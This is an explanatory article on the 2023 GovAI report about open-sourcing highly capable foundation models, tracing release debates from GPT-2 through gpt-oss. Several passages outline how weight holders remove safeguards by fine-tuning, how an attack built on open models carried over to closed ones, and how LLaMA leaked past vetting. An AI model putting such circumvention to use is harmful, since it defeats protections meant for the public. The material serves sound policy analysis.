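# The 2023 GovAI report "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models"

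## The dispute over releasing model weights, 2019 to September 2023

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and 20 colleagues, is a policy report on whether AI developers should let anyone download their most powerful models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published it in September 2023. Seger and her colleagues accepted that open release had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI work, but argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to release this way, at least at first. They also looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

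Twelve of the 22 authors gave GovAI as an affiliation. The others came from universities such as Cambridge and Harvard, from policy groups such as the Legal Priorities Project, and from the AI institute Mila in Montreal. According to a notice on the first page, authorship does not imply that an author or their employer endorses every claim. The authors thanked nine people for comments, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a collective that publishes its models in full, and Peter Cihon of the code-sharing site GitHub. The Institute for Law & AI reissued the report as a working paper in October 2023.

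### What a download hands over

A foundation model is an AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which ran ChatGPT in 2023, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A language model like GPT-4 takes in a sequence of words, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that store what it has learned. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions. The architecture is the code that determines how the numbers combine. Someone who has both the weights and the architecture still needs a program to run them, but Seger and colleagues point out that a developer can easily write one or get a chatbot to do it.

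In 2023, the computing needed to train a leading model cost between $10 million and $100 million, by the report's figures, while the weights usually fit in a file of less than 256 gigabytes. Anyone who copies the file gets most of what that money bought. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples to change what it does. Fine-tuning takes much less computing than the original training, and the report says it requires about the knowledge taught in a graduate machine learning course.

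The alternative to releasing weights is an API, an interface through which people use a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can log or refuse users' requests, change the model, or close their accounts.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why releasing a model's weights differs so much from offering access through an API. Weights are information that also works as a tool on a suitable computer. An API lets people use the tool within limits the developer sets, without giving them the information. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone who has them can pass them on. If the developer later finds a flaw and issues a repaired version, nobody has to switch to it, and a user who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old one.

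A developer also cannot publish just enough of a model to allow good uses but not bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not produce any text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the whole chatbot.

Structured access is Shevlane's name for letting people use a model under conditions that the developer can enforce. It requires controls on who can use the model and for what, and further controls to stop users from getting around these limits by altering or rebuilding the model. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could access through an API from 2020. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI restricted access for commercial reasons as well as out of fear of mass-produced disinformation,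 and the two motives have been hard to separate since.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters (in practice, weights) and was trained on text from eight million web pages. OpenAI released a much smaller version and the code to run it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse and spam in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

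AI researchers had usually shared their trained models, and many objected when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity.

OpenAI then published GPT-2 in a staged release, starting with the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) dates the version with 124 million parameters to February 2019, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower counts for the smaller models.) Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so the company hoped to learn from how people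 used each one before releasing the next. Researchers at Stanford University later wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that the purpose was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

OpenAI gave four outside institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2 for research, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that it could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists. OpenAI's own detector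 caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on by itself.

By November 2019 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2. The delay may have helped, or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI was also monitoring public forums used by amateurs, and could see little of what governments or organised criminals were doing. A staged release limits access only until someone else can build the same thing, and students at Brown University had meanwhile built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the method and released the smaller versions.

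### Six degrees of access

By early 2023 developers were releasing models in so many different ways that "open" and "closed" no longer described them. Irene Solaiman, lead author of the GPT-2 study and by then at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, proposed a finer scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ordered the options in six levels:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples |
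|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use successive versions as they come out | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Build software on the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, on the developer's servers | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter their own copy, though parts such as the training data may stay private | Meta's OPT-175B |
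| Fully open | Download every component, including data and training code | GPT-J, BLOOM |

More open release makes outside research and audits easier but misuse harder to control, while more closed release leaves a few rich companies making the decisions for everyone else. The scale is imperfect because staged release describes a timetable more than a level of access, and GPT-2 itself ended up downloadable. Solaiman also treated gating, the vetting of users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. She found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had mostly been released near the open end, while large companies had tended to restrict their stronger models since GPT-2.

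Seger and colleagues reproduced this gradient and called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, because a model has several components and what outsiders can do depends on which ones are released. Weights and architecture together are enough to run and fine-tune a model, while training code without weights is useful mainly to someone who can pay for the training. A rule with only two categories, "open" and "closed", would either forbid harmless sharing or permit dangerous sharing.

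### The LLaMA leak

A gated download, which gives the weights only to vetted recipients, looks like the natural compromise. Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried this on 24 February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). It approved researchers' applications one by one and licensed the models only for noncommercial research. Meta wanted scientists without large computing budgets to be able to study such models, and said it vetted applicants to prevent misuse.

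Meta's restrictions on who could download the model lasted about a week. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan on a Friday in early March, and copies spread by torrent, a way of sharing files among many computers. Meta stood by its release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the outcome was worse than either full openness or full closure, because the general public still had little access but any malicious person who looked for the model could get it. Only weeks before, Solaiman had warned that restricting downloads is technically unreliable because researchers share things with one another. The image generator Stable Diffusion had already leaked in 2022, 12 days into its staged release.

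In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak (US Senate letter, 2023). They asked what risk assessment the company had done and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators acknowledged that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. VentureBeat reported that supporters of open-source AI still took the letter as a threat.

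The episode showed that vetting recipients does not keep weights private, but it provided much less evidence of harm. The senators' one actual example was Tinder conversations automated with LLaMA. Otherwise, they described what spammers and criminals might do.

### Llama 2 and the word "open-source"

Meta dropped the access restrictions for its next model, Llama 2. On 18 July 2023 it released the model and its weights free for research and commercial use, and called it open source (Meta 2023). The company said this was also safer, because thousands of outside developers would test the model and find its problems.

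Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, however, required a company to get separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out. Companies that grew to that size later did not need it. The licence also prohibited anyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve a rival language model, and a use policy ruled out many purposes, including weapons and the operation of critical infrastructure.

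The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, concluded that these terms meant Llama 2 was not open source. The definition forbids a licence to discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of use, and the organisation argued in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Llama 2's licence did both. It reasoned that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well, so developers should not need the owner's permission. It made the same complaint about the Llama 3 models a year later.

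Seger and colleagues reported this objection and agreed that Llama 2 was not open-source in the traditional sense. Their report nevertheless calls a model open-source if at least its architecture and trained weights are free for anyone to download, whatever the licence says. They set licences aside because a developer can hardly detect or punish a breach once copies are everywhere, and because a contract will not deter a person planning serious harm. This is reasonable for a study of misuse, but the report therefore counts as open-source many models that the Open Source Initiative would not, and that most people now call open-weight. The definition also means that, although the gradient makes finer distinctions, the report's main question depends on one point along it, where the weights leave the developer's control.

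### The case for openness in 2023

On 28 April 2023, before the report appeared, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI datasets and models, defended open release in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which addressed the draft AI Act. Research networks and the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies, supported the letter. The signatories argued that publishing models lets researchers and authorities audit them and prepare countermeasures. They also argued that small firms could build on such models without depending on a few large suppliers, and that hospitals or ministries, for example, could adapt one without sending private data to a vendor. They feared that treating every foundation model as high-risk would end this work in Europe. They asked instead for rules in proportion to risk, and for public supercomputers on which the highest-risk systems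 could be tested in isolation.

Jeremy Howard, who had reported on the GPT-2 dispute four years earlier, went further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper from that summer that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most advanced models. Howard argued that a foundation model, like a computer or a pen, is a general-purpose device, and nobody can guarantee that one will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service built on it, while people inside the developer keep full access. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, he argued, those insiders will gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments.

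Howard argued that others would then try to get the same access. States and large companies could spend the roughly $100 million that a model costs, and criminals could bribe or steal, so the rules would mainly deny models to the people who obey them. He preferred to regulate what people do with AI, particularly in risky settings such as medicine, and to let the widest possible range of experts use the best models to develop defences.

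Howard's argument is strongest on concentrated power, which any system of restricted access has to address. It is weaker on theft, because a government's ability to steal or train a model does not show that a lone extremist could do the same. Restrictions may still work against extremists even if they fail against governments. Howard also conceded that an open model can never have the safety guarantees of a closed one, because anyone can fine-tune it.

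The two camps agreed on more of the facts than the tone of the debate suggests. Howard took it for granted that weights would leak, and Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent. They disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Howard's evidence came from ordinary software, such as the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, which were developed openly and now run much of the internet. LAION used the Linux example again in a second letter, *Towards a Transparent AI Future*, on 21 September 2023. Neither Howard nor LAION had comparable evidence about model weights, and Seger and colleagues thought the analogy with software failed.

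## The report's argument in September 2023

Seger and colleagues defined highly capable foundation models as models that perform well across many cognitive tasks, often matching or beating a human. They argued that some of these models may soon carry extreme risks, and that publishing such a model's weights would probably worsen those risks on balance, although it would also help people working to counter them. They also argued that developers could achieve many of the goals of openness in less risky ways, such as structured access and staged release. They therefore concluded that developers should not open-source some of these models, at least initially.

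The report defined an extreme risk as a risk of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. To indicate the scale, it cited a paper led by Toby Shevlane that described tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The premise that there are other routes to benefits such as outside safety research does not show that any model is dangerous, but it means that less is lost by being cautious. If publishing the weights were the only way to get that research, a society might reasonably accept a good deal of risk to have it.

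This argument does not imply that any model available in 2023 was too dangerous to publish. In an interview with Filan (2023), who hosts the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Seger said she thought no existing system could do this kind of harm, and called the report "not an anti-open source paper". The evidence for the first premise was limited to early signs. Before GPT-4's release, for example, a tester used it to find the formula of a new molecule and order the substance to their house. An experimental system called CounterCloud picked out political articles, wrote replies and promoted them through fake journalists. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, thought the help its models could give to biological misuse was "likely small today" but might become serious in two to three years. These examples show that models were moving toward dangerous capabilities, but give little indication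 of how far away those capabilities were.

### Misuse and the spread of flaws

The report divides the risks of open release into malicious use and the spread of unresolved flaws. Malicious use is a risk because someone who holds the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, or fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, without the developer seeing it. In 2023 nobody had a reliable way to prevent this. Protections for open-weight models were still immature in November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and people had by then produced many versions with the safeguards disabled.

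Seger and colleagues noted that giving a model a new dangerous ability is harder than removing a filter, because the fine-tuning requires suitable data, computing power and skill. Their concern therefore applies most directly to a model that already has the ability but refuses to use it. Publishing one model can also expose others to attack. In July 2023, researchers used open models to develop an attack that also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude.

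"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" lists misuses ranging from scams and propaganda to state surveillance, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument depends mainly on cyberattacks and weapons, because a government that wants to watch its population can usually build or buy what it needs, and most scams fall well short of an extreme risk.

Flaws in a published model can spread without anyone intending harm. Companies build products on the model, and those products inherit its biases and weaknesses. Companies may also fine-tune the model, use it for tasks its developer never tested, or connect it to other software. AutoGPT, an application built on OpenAI's models, let them work through a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one request at a time. If the developer later repairs the model, everyone who downloaded it has to replace their copy.

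Some users will not want to install safety updates to a model, because these often remove a function, whereas updates to ordinary software usually make the program work better. The report gives the example of an image generator that can produce nude art. If a new version refuses to produce it, an artist who wants that function has a reason to keep the old version, and perhaps not to report its flaws.

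This is a plausible account of incentives, but Seger told Filan that she did not know whether good data existed on how users of AI models had behaved. Filan offered a counterexample. Researchers had found easy ways to trick KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, into losing. Its developers tried to fix the flaw, the researchers tested the fixes, and people wanted the new versions because the flaw made the program play worse. Users are likely to refuse an update only when it restricts something they want to do, not when it corrects mistakes or makes the model harder for strangers to manipulate.

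### What Llama 2 cost to train and to run

Seger and colleagues used the costs of Llama-2-70B, the largest version of Llama 2, as part of their answer to the objection that a limited supply of skilled people and computing might keep misuse rare. *Llama 2*, Meta's technical paper on the models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), reported that pretraining this version took 1,720,320 GPU-hours. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most of the computing for AI, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. At $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $1.7 million to $3.4 million.

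Running the model costs far less than training it. Its weights take up about 129 gigabytes and each of the chips holds 80, so a user needs two. Renting both at about $2 an hour each costs about $96 a day. For the price of the training, someone could run one copy continuously for 49 to 98 years.

Touvron and colleagues counted it as a benefit of open release that other companies would not have to pay the training cost again. A criminal saves the same money, so the cost gap alone does not determine whether release is wise.

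The training figure also covers only one training run for one model. The four sizes that Meta trained took 3,311,616 GPU-hours together, and staff, data and human feedback cost extra, so the true gap is wider than in the example. The $96 pays for a day of text, but not for the skill to judge whether that text is right, the data to fine-tune the model for a special purpose, or the laboratory and materials that a biological or chemical attack would require.

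Seger and colleagues replied that a few good outputs might be enough in some fields, for example when an attacker needs only one weakness in a power grid's software. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for pathogens, which someone still has to make. Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4 in Meta's own comparison, so the example illustrates the price of access to a model rather than the danger of Llama 2 itself.

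The price of training a model to any fixed level of ability also falls quickly. According to the report, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally capable model could in theory be trained for $450,000. Withholding weights therefore delays wider access until more people can afford to train a similar model. This fits the words "at least initially", but the value of restriction then depends on what defenders do during the delay.

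### Attackers, defenders and five factors

Both sides can use a published model. The offence-defence balance is the question of which side gains more, and the report takes its framework from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote it after the dispute over GPT-2, in which researchers on both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security. There, people who find a bug commonly warn the software's maker first and publish the details later. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lesson carried over to AI, and identified five factors that decide who benefits from publication:

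| Factor | A software bug | A flaw in a published model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession: would people get the knowledge anyway? | Often yes, because bugs are fairly easy to find | Less often, because few people can train a leading model themselves |
| Capacity to absorb and apply it | Varies, but a ready-made attack program needs little skill | Running the model is easy, while fine-tuning takes training and data |
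| Resources for finding solutions | Many programmers can read the code and suggest a repair | Many people can look for flaws, but outside researchers may lack the computing to study the largest models |
| Availability of solutions | A patch often takes only weeks and removes the fault | Repairs are slow and partial, because nobody fully understands how the model works |
| Cost of spreading them | Low where updates install automatically | High, because each holder of a copy must choose to replace it |

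On these factors, publication tends to favour defenders for bugs and may favour attackers for models. The contrast in the last row is less sharp than it looks, because software spreads its flaws too. Seger and colleagues wrote that software patches reach users easily through automatic updates, but also that developers who build on open-source software more often than not fail to install them.

Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for treating AI as a special case was also different. They thought that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a voice they know, which no update to a model can fix. Seger and colleagues mentioned this problem but gave more space to technical ones, such as the difficulty of tracing a model's bad behaviour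 to its source.

Open models might make it harder to repair flaws in the models themselves but easier to repair weaknesses in the world that a model helps someone attack, for instance if thousands of engineers use them to find holes in their own networks. When Filan put a version of this to Seger, with one person using AI to design a pathogen and another using it to design a treatment, she saw the point but feared an arms race and preferred to prevent the misuse. The report does not work through this possibility for each kind of attack, and much of the disagreement with supporters of open release, such as Jeremy Howard, is about it.

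Counterfactual possession has become more important as more models have been released. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to give the most help to people who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have produced it, and warned against judging the risk only by the most capable attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expressed part of this in a formula. Suppose each member of a group finds an equivalent model elsewhere at random, at an average rate of λ times a year. The chance that a given member still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth *q* to that person, publishing it adds *q* × e^(−λt) to the value they could otherwise expect to have by then.

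In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, who often lack the money or contacts to find a substitute. After one year, about 39% of those attackers and 50% of those defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release then helps the defenders more. But an opportunistic attacker with no other source gains the whole of *q*, and there may be many such attackers. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and each of the four release policies that Commey compared came out best under some sets of rates.

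Seger and colleagues called their conclusion about the balance between attack and defence tentative. They wrote that it would vary with the model, its uses and the components released, and that better defences might change it. They were more confident that open release favours attackers more for AI than for ordinary software. But their argument requires a stronger claim, because publication could help defenders less for AI than for software and still help them more than it helps attackers.

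The stronger claim has some later support in cybersecurity. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 poll in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have an advantage, at least in the short term. However, the poll records informed opinion and cannot show how much of that advantage comes from open weights.

### A prudent assumption without a forecast

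Early in the report, Seger and colleagues wrote that it is "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. In footnote 30, near the end, they say they are not predicting how risky that generation will be. The two statements don't contradict each other, because people can take precautions against a risk without predicting that it will occur. A precautionary assumption is a good reason to test models and prepare for trouble, but withholding a particular model requires evidence about that model.

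In the footnote, the authors restate the claim as a duty to assess the risks, and a willingness not to open-source a model if the risks outweigh the benefits. This version is hard to disagree with, and even LAION had asked for something similar when defending open release. The abstract sounds bolder because it refers to models "likely to be developed in the near future", but there the authors still say only that open-sourcing them "may" be too risky. Some of this unevenness may be because the report has 22 authors. Seger told Filan that the notice about authors not endorsing every claim also applied to her.

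By 2026 there was a firmer basis for forecasting when open-weight models might gain dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models, so a dangerous ability found in a closed model gives some warning of when an open one may have it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that open-weight models could soon cross critical risk thresholds, since closed developers had reported that their own models were approaching them.

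Seger and colleagues referred to a critical level of capability without saying where it lies. The closest they came to defining it was borrowing ASL-3, a category from Anthropic's safety policy. It covers models with low-level autonomous abilities, and models that would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with tools such as search engines. It is unclear how large an increase counts as substantial, so two developers could accept every premise of the report, look at the same test results and make opposite decisions.

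The report also gave no method for weighing risk against benefit. The harms are rare and catastrophic, while the benefits are common and spread across research, business and public life. The five factors do not help with this weighing, because Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, and warned that their framework should be only one input to a decision.

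Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who helped write the report, published *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in 2024. The paper distinguishes a capability threshold, which specifies what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards, from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use risk thresholds. In British nuclear regulation, for example, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An equivalent for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack costing X by more than Y percentage points.

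Koessler and colleagues did not specify X and Y. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide a release, and advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators had the most legitimacy to answer the remaining questions of value: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of safety measures, and how to deal with uncertainty. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of open-weight release that depend on demonstrated safety, which would put more of the burden of proof on the developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still raises the question of how to tell when the risks of release are too high.

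Filan also objected that a model too dangerous to release openly may be too dangerous for anyone to have, including the company that built it. A threshold for release would not remove this difficulty. The argument works only if some models are safe enough to build and offer under control, but not safe enough to give away. Seger replied that a coordinated halt to AI development was unlikely, and that people are easier to protect if the most dangerous systems do not spread widely. Her answer makes the case depend heavily on whether developers can keep control of such models while sharing their benefits.

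## The alternatives and recommendations, and their use since 2023

Seger and colleagues examined three benefits that supporters expect from open release: outside evaluation of models, faster progress, and wider control over the technology. They asked how much each benefit depends on publishing the weights and whether developers could provide it in another way. They did not expect the alternatives to make up for everything lost by withholding the weights.

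### Letting outsiders examine a model

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" describes open-sourcing a model as a useful but largely replaceable way to deal with ordinary bugs, such as interface glitches or leaks of user data. People with the full code find more bugs and can send back fixes, but a developer can also pay for bug reports and fix the bugs itself.

Some abilities are harder to find because they surface months after release or only when someone fine-tunes the model. Finding them takes many people who are free to alter the weights. Open release gives them that freedom, but it gives the same freedom to anyone looking for new ways to misuse the model. An API can also allow fine-tuning, but the developer may limit the data or the amount of training, sometimes to protect its business.

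Seger and colleagues proposed staged release as one alternative to open-sourcing. Developers would offer successively larger versions of a model through an API and watch how people used each one, whereas GPT-2's staged release made the weights public. If a developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, that is a strong sign that open release would lead to misuse, because users could remove the same safeguards from a downloaded copy. Staged release delays access for people who would benefit from the model, and rivals that skip the process can take the market unless regulation applies to the whole industry.

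Developers can also let vetted auditors and red teams (groups that attack a model to find its dangers) test it before release. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 this way. Testers who need to fine-tune the model could receive a gated download, though it could leak as LLaMA did. They could instead use a research API, which gives approved researchers wider permissions than ordinary customers. In 2023 the research API was still mostly a proposal.

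Seger and colleagues worried that developers would choose friendly auditors, and nobody yet had a good way to judge auditors' skill. They suggested that governments consider making audits mandatory for large and potentially dangerous models, and that auditors publish their reports or send them to a government overseer.

Safety bounties avoid the problem of choosing who takes part, since anyone can report a failure and claim a reward. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed. A single trial is weak evidence, and nobody knows what the contestants would have found with access to the model's weights.

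### Integration, safety and capability

The report divides progress into three kinds. Integration progress means finding new uses for a model, as when the language-learning app Duolingo built a tutor on OpenAI's technology. Safety progress makes models more reliable and easier to understand, and capability progress makes them more powerful.

Seger and colleagues thought open release helps integration most, because a company with the weights can adapt the model and test it thoroughly inside its own product. They proposed two substitutes. Plugins connect a hosted model to another service after a review. Gated downloads require know-your-customer checks, in which the developer records who the recipients are, what they plan to do and who funds them. The developer could also put a unique fingerprint in each copy of the weights. Plugins seem the weaker substitute, because a firm that relies on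 one still depends on a large supplier, which was one of LAION's complaints.

Safety researchers need different kinds of access to a model. They can often measure its abilities by sending it questions, while research on aligning it with people's values usually requires fine-tuning. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, needs nearly full access. Seger and colleagues argued that publishing the largest models would have helped interpretability research little in 2023. Its methods were then too immature to work on models of that size, though this reason weakens as the methods improve. They also argued that many outside researchers lacked the computers to run such models.

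If developers decide who gets research access, they may favour people they know or who serve their commercial interests. They can also steer nominally independent research through the permissions they grant. Seger and colleagues proposed that a body representing several interests should decide instead, and named Britain's new Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" predicted that open release would contribute least to capability progress, because a few companies held most of the computing power, data and staff. It also questioned whether faster progress is a benefit unless the good it does grows faster than the danger.

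The report's main example of integration progress was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an inexpensive way to fine-tune a model. The report credited LoRA to open-source communities that needed to save money and computing, and described it as improving a smaller model by training it on a stronger model's outputs. Both statements are wrong. Hu, Shen and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), and it doesn't require a stronger model.

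LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. If W₀ is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses W₀ + BA, where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is a small number. Training changes only B and A, which together contain *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers, while a full correction would contain *d* × *k*. In the GPT-3 tables that Hu and colleagues adapted, *d* and *k* are both 12,288, so a full correction to one table has about 151 million numbers, and the LoRA version with *r* = 4 has 98,304. LoRA reduced the file that stores each adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, although the user still needs the original model to run it.

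Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. Those outputs can also be the training examples for LoRA, which may explain the confusion. The report's broader point still holds, because Microsoft published LoRA's code and anyone with downloaded weights can use the method. But LoRA is poor evidence that open release produces breakthroughs, because a company laboratory invented it and the largest experiments used GPT-3, whose weights were never public.

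### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Supporters of open release often say that it democratises AI. Seger and colleagues separated four things this can mean:

| What more people share in | How far open release helps | Other measures in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Most directly, since outsiders can study and change the model, though few can afford to train one | Education, technical support and access to computing |
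| Use | Developers can adapt the model to more needs, but most people also require a simple interface | Letting a designated user run a risky system and share what it produces, such as new medicines |
| Profits | Users pay the developer less, and large companies face more competition | Taxes, pledges to give away windfall profits, payment for training data |
| Governance | Least, since the wider public gains little say over major decisions | Citizens' assemblies, oversight boards and regulation |

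Open release can even strengthen the company behind it. Outside programmers improve the model without pay, the company puts their best work into its own products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. Open-source communities are also fairly uniform in wealth, culture and gender, so giving them influence is different from giving it to the public.

For governance, the report suggests assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, or online platforms such as Pol.is that collect and summarise opinions. Meta had already run deliberations in several countries, and OpenAI was offering grants for similar experiments. A company could go further and give a public trust a "golden share" that outvotes all its other shares. Seger and colleagues thought the public should probably also influence the decision to release a model.

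A citizens' assembly gives people a say, but a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines needs a copy. An assembly also wouldn't address Howard's fear of insiders with exclusive access unless the law or the company's own rules made its decisions binding. Nearly all of the alternatives require the developer's permission, so the part of openness they replace least well is people's ability to use a downloaded model without asking anyone.

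### The five recommendations

Seger and colleagues ended with five recommendations, which they called incomplete and preliminary.

1. Some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish at first, and developers and governments should accept this. A developer can still release a withheld model later, once society has better defences.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before publishing a model, including what people could do by modifying it. Safeguards are often so easy to remove that the model is safer without the dangerous ability. Users could easily disable the safety filter in the first Stable Diffusion, so its maker removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions.
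3. Developers should work out why they want to publish a model, and then consider whether they could achieve the same goals with less risk. Many of the alternatives let them change course after release.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on detailed standards for releasing each component of a model, because different combinations make different activities possible.
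5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high, because developers may not act voluntarily. Liability for foreseeable harm is flexible, but it is difficult to prove when a criminal misuses the model, and it applies only after release. Regulation can act earlier. It costs more to comply with, however, and companies may influence the regulator or use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

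The first recommendation rules out open release only when someone has found that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, so its effect depends on who makes that assessment and whether anyone can compel a developer to act on it. Developers and governments have since done several of the things the report proposed, though not necessarily because of the report.

### Testing a modified gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. It first carried out the kind of assessment that the second recommendation describes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous the larger of the two models could become if a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing modified it for biology or cyberattacks. They made such versions, kept them private,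 and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model's capability in biology is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the modified model did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

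Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss carried little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and tools already pose. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. They did not modify the rival models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do and may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI's own advisory group judged the results, although SecureBio and other outsiders gave feedback.

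Wallace and colleagues themselves pointed out a further weakness of comparing a model with existing ones, which is that several releases could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level. They therefore advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

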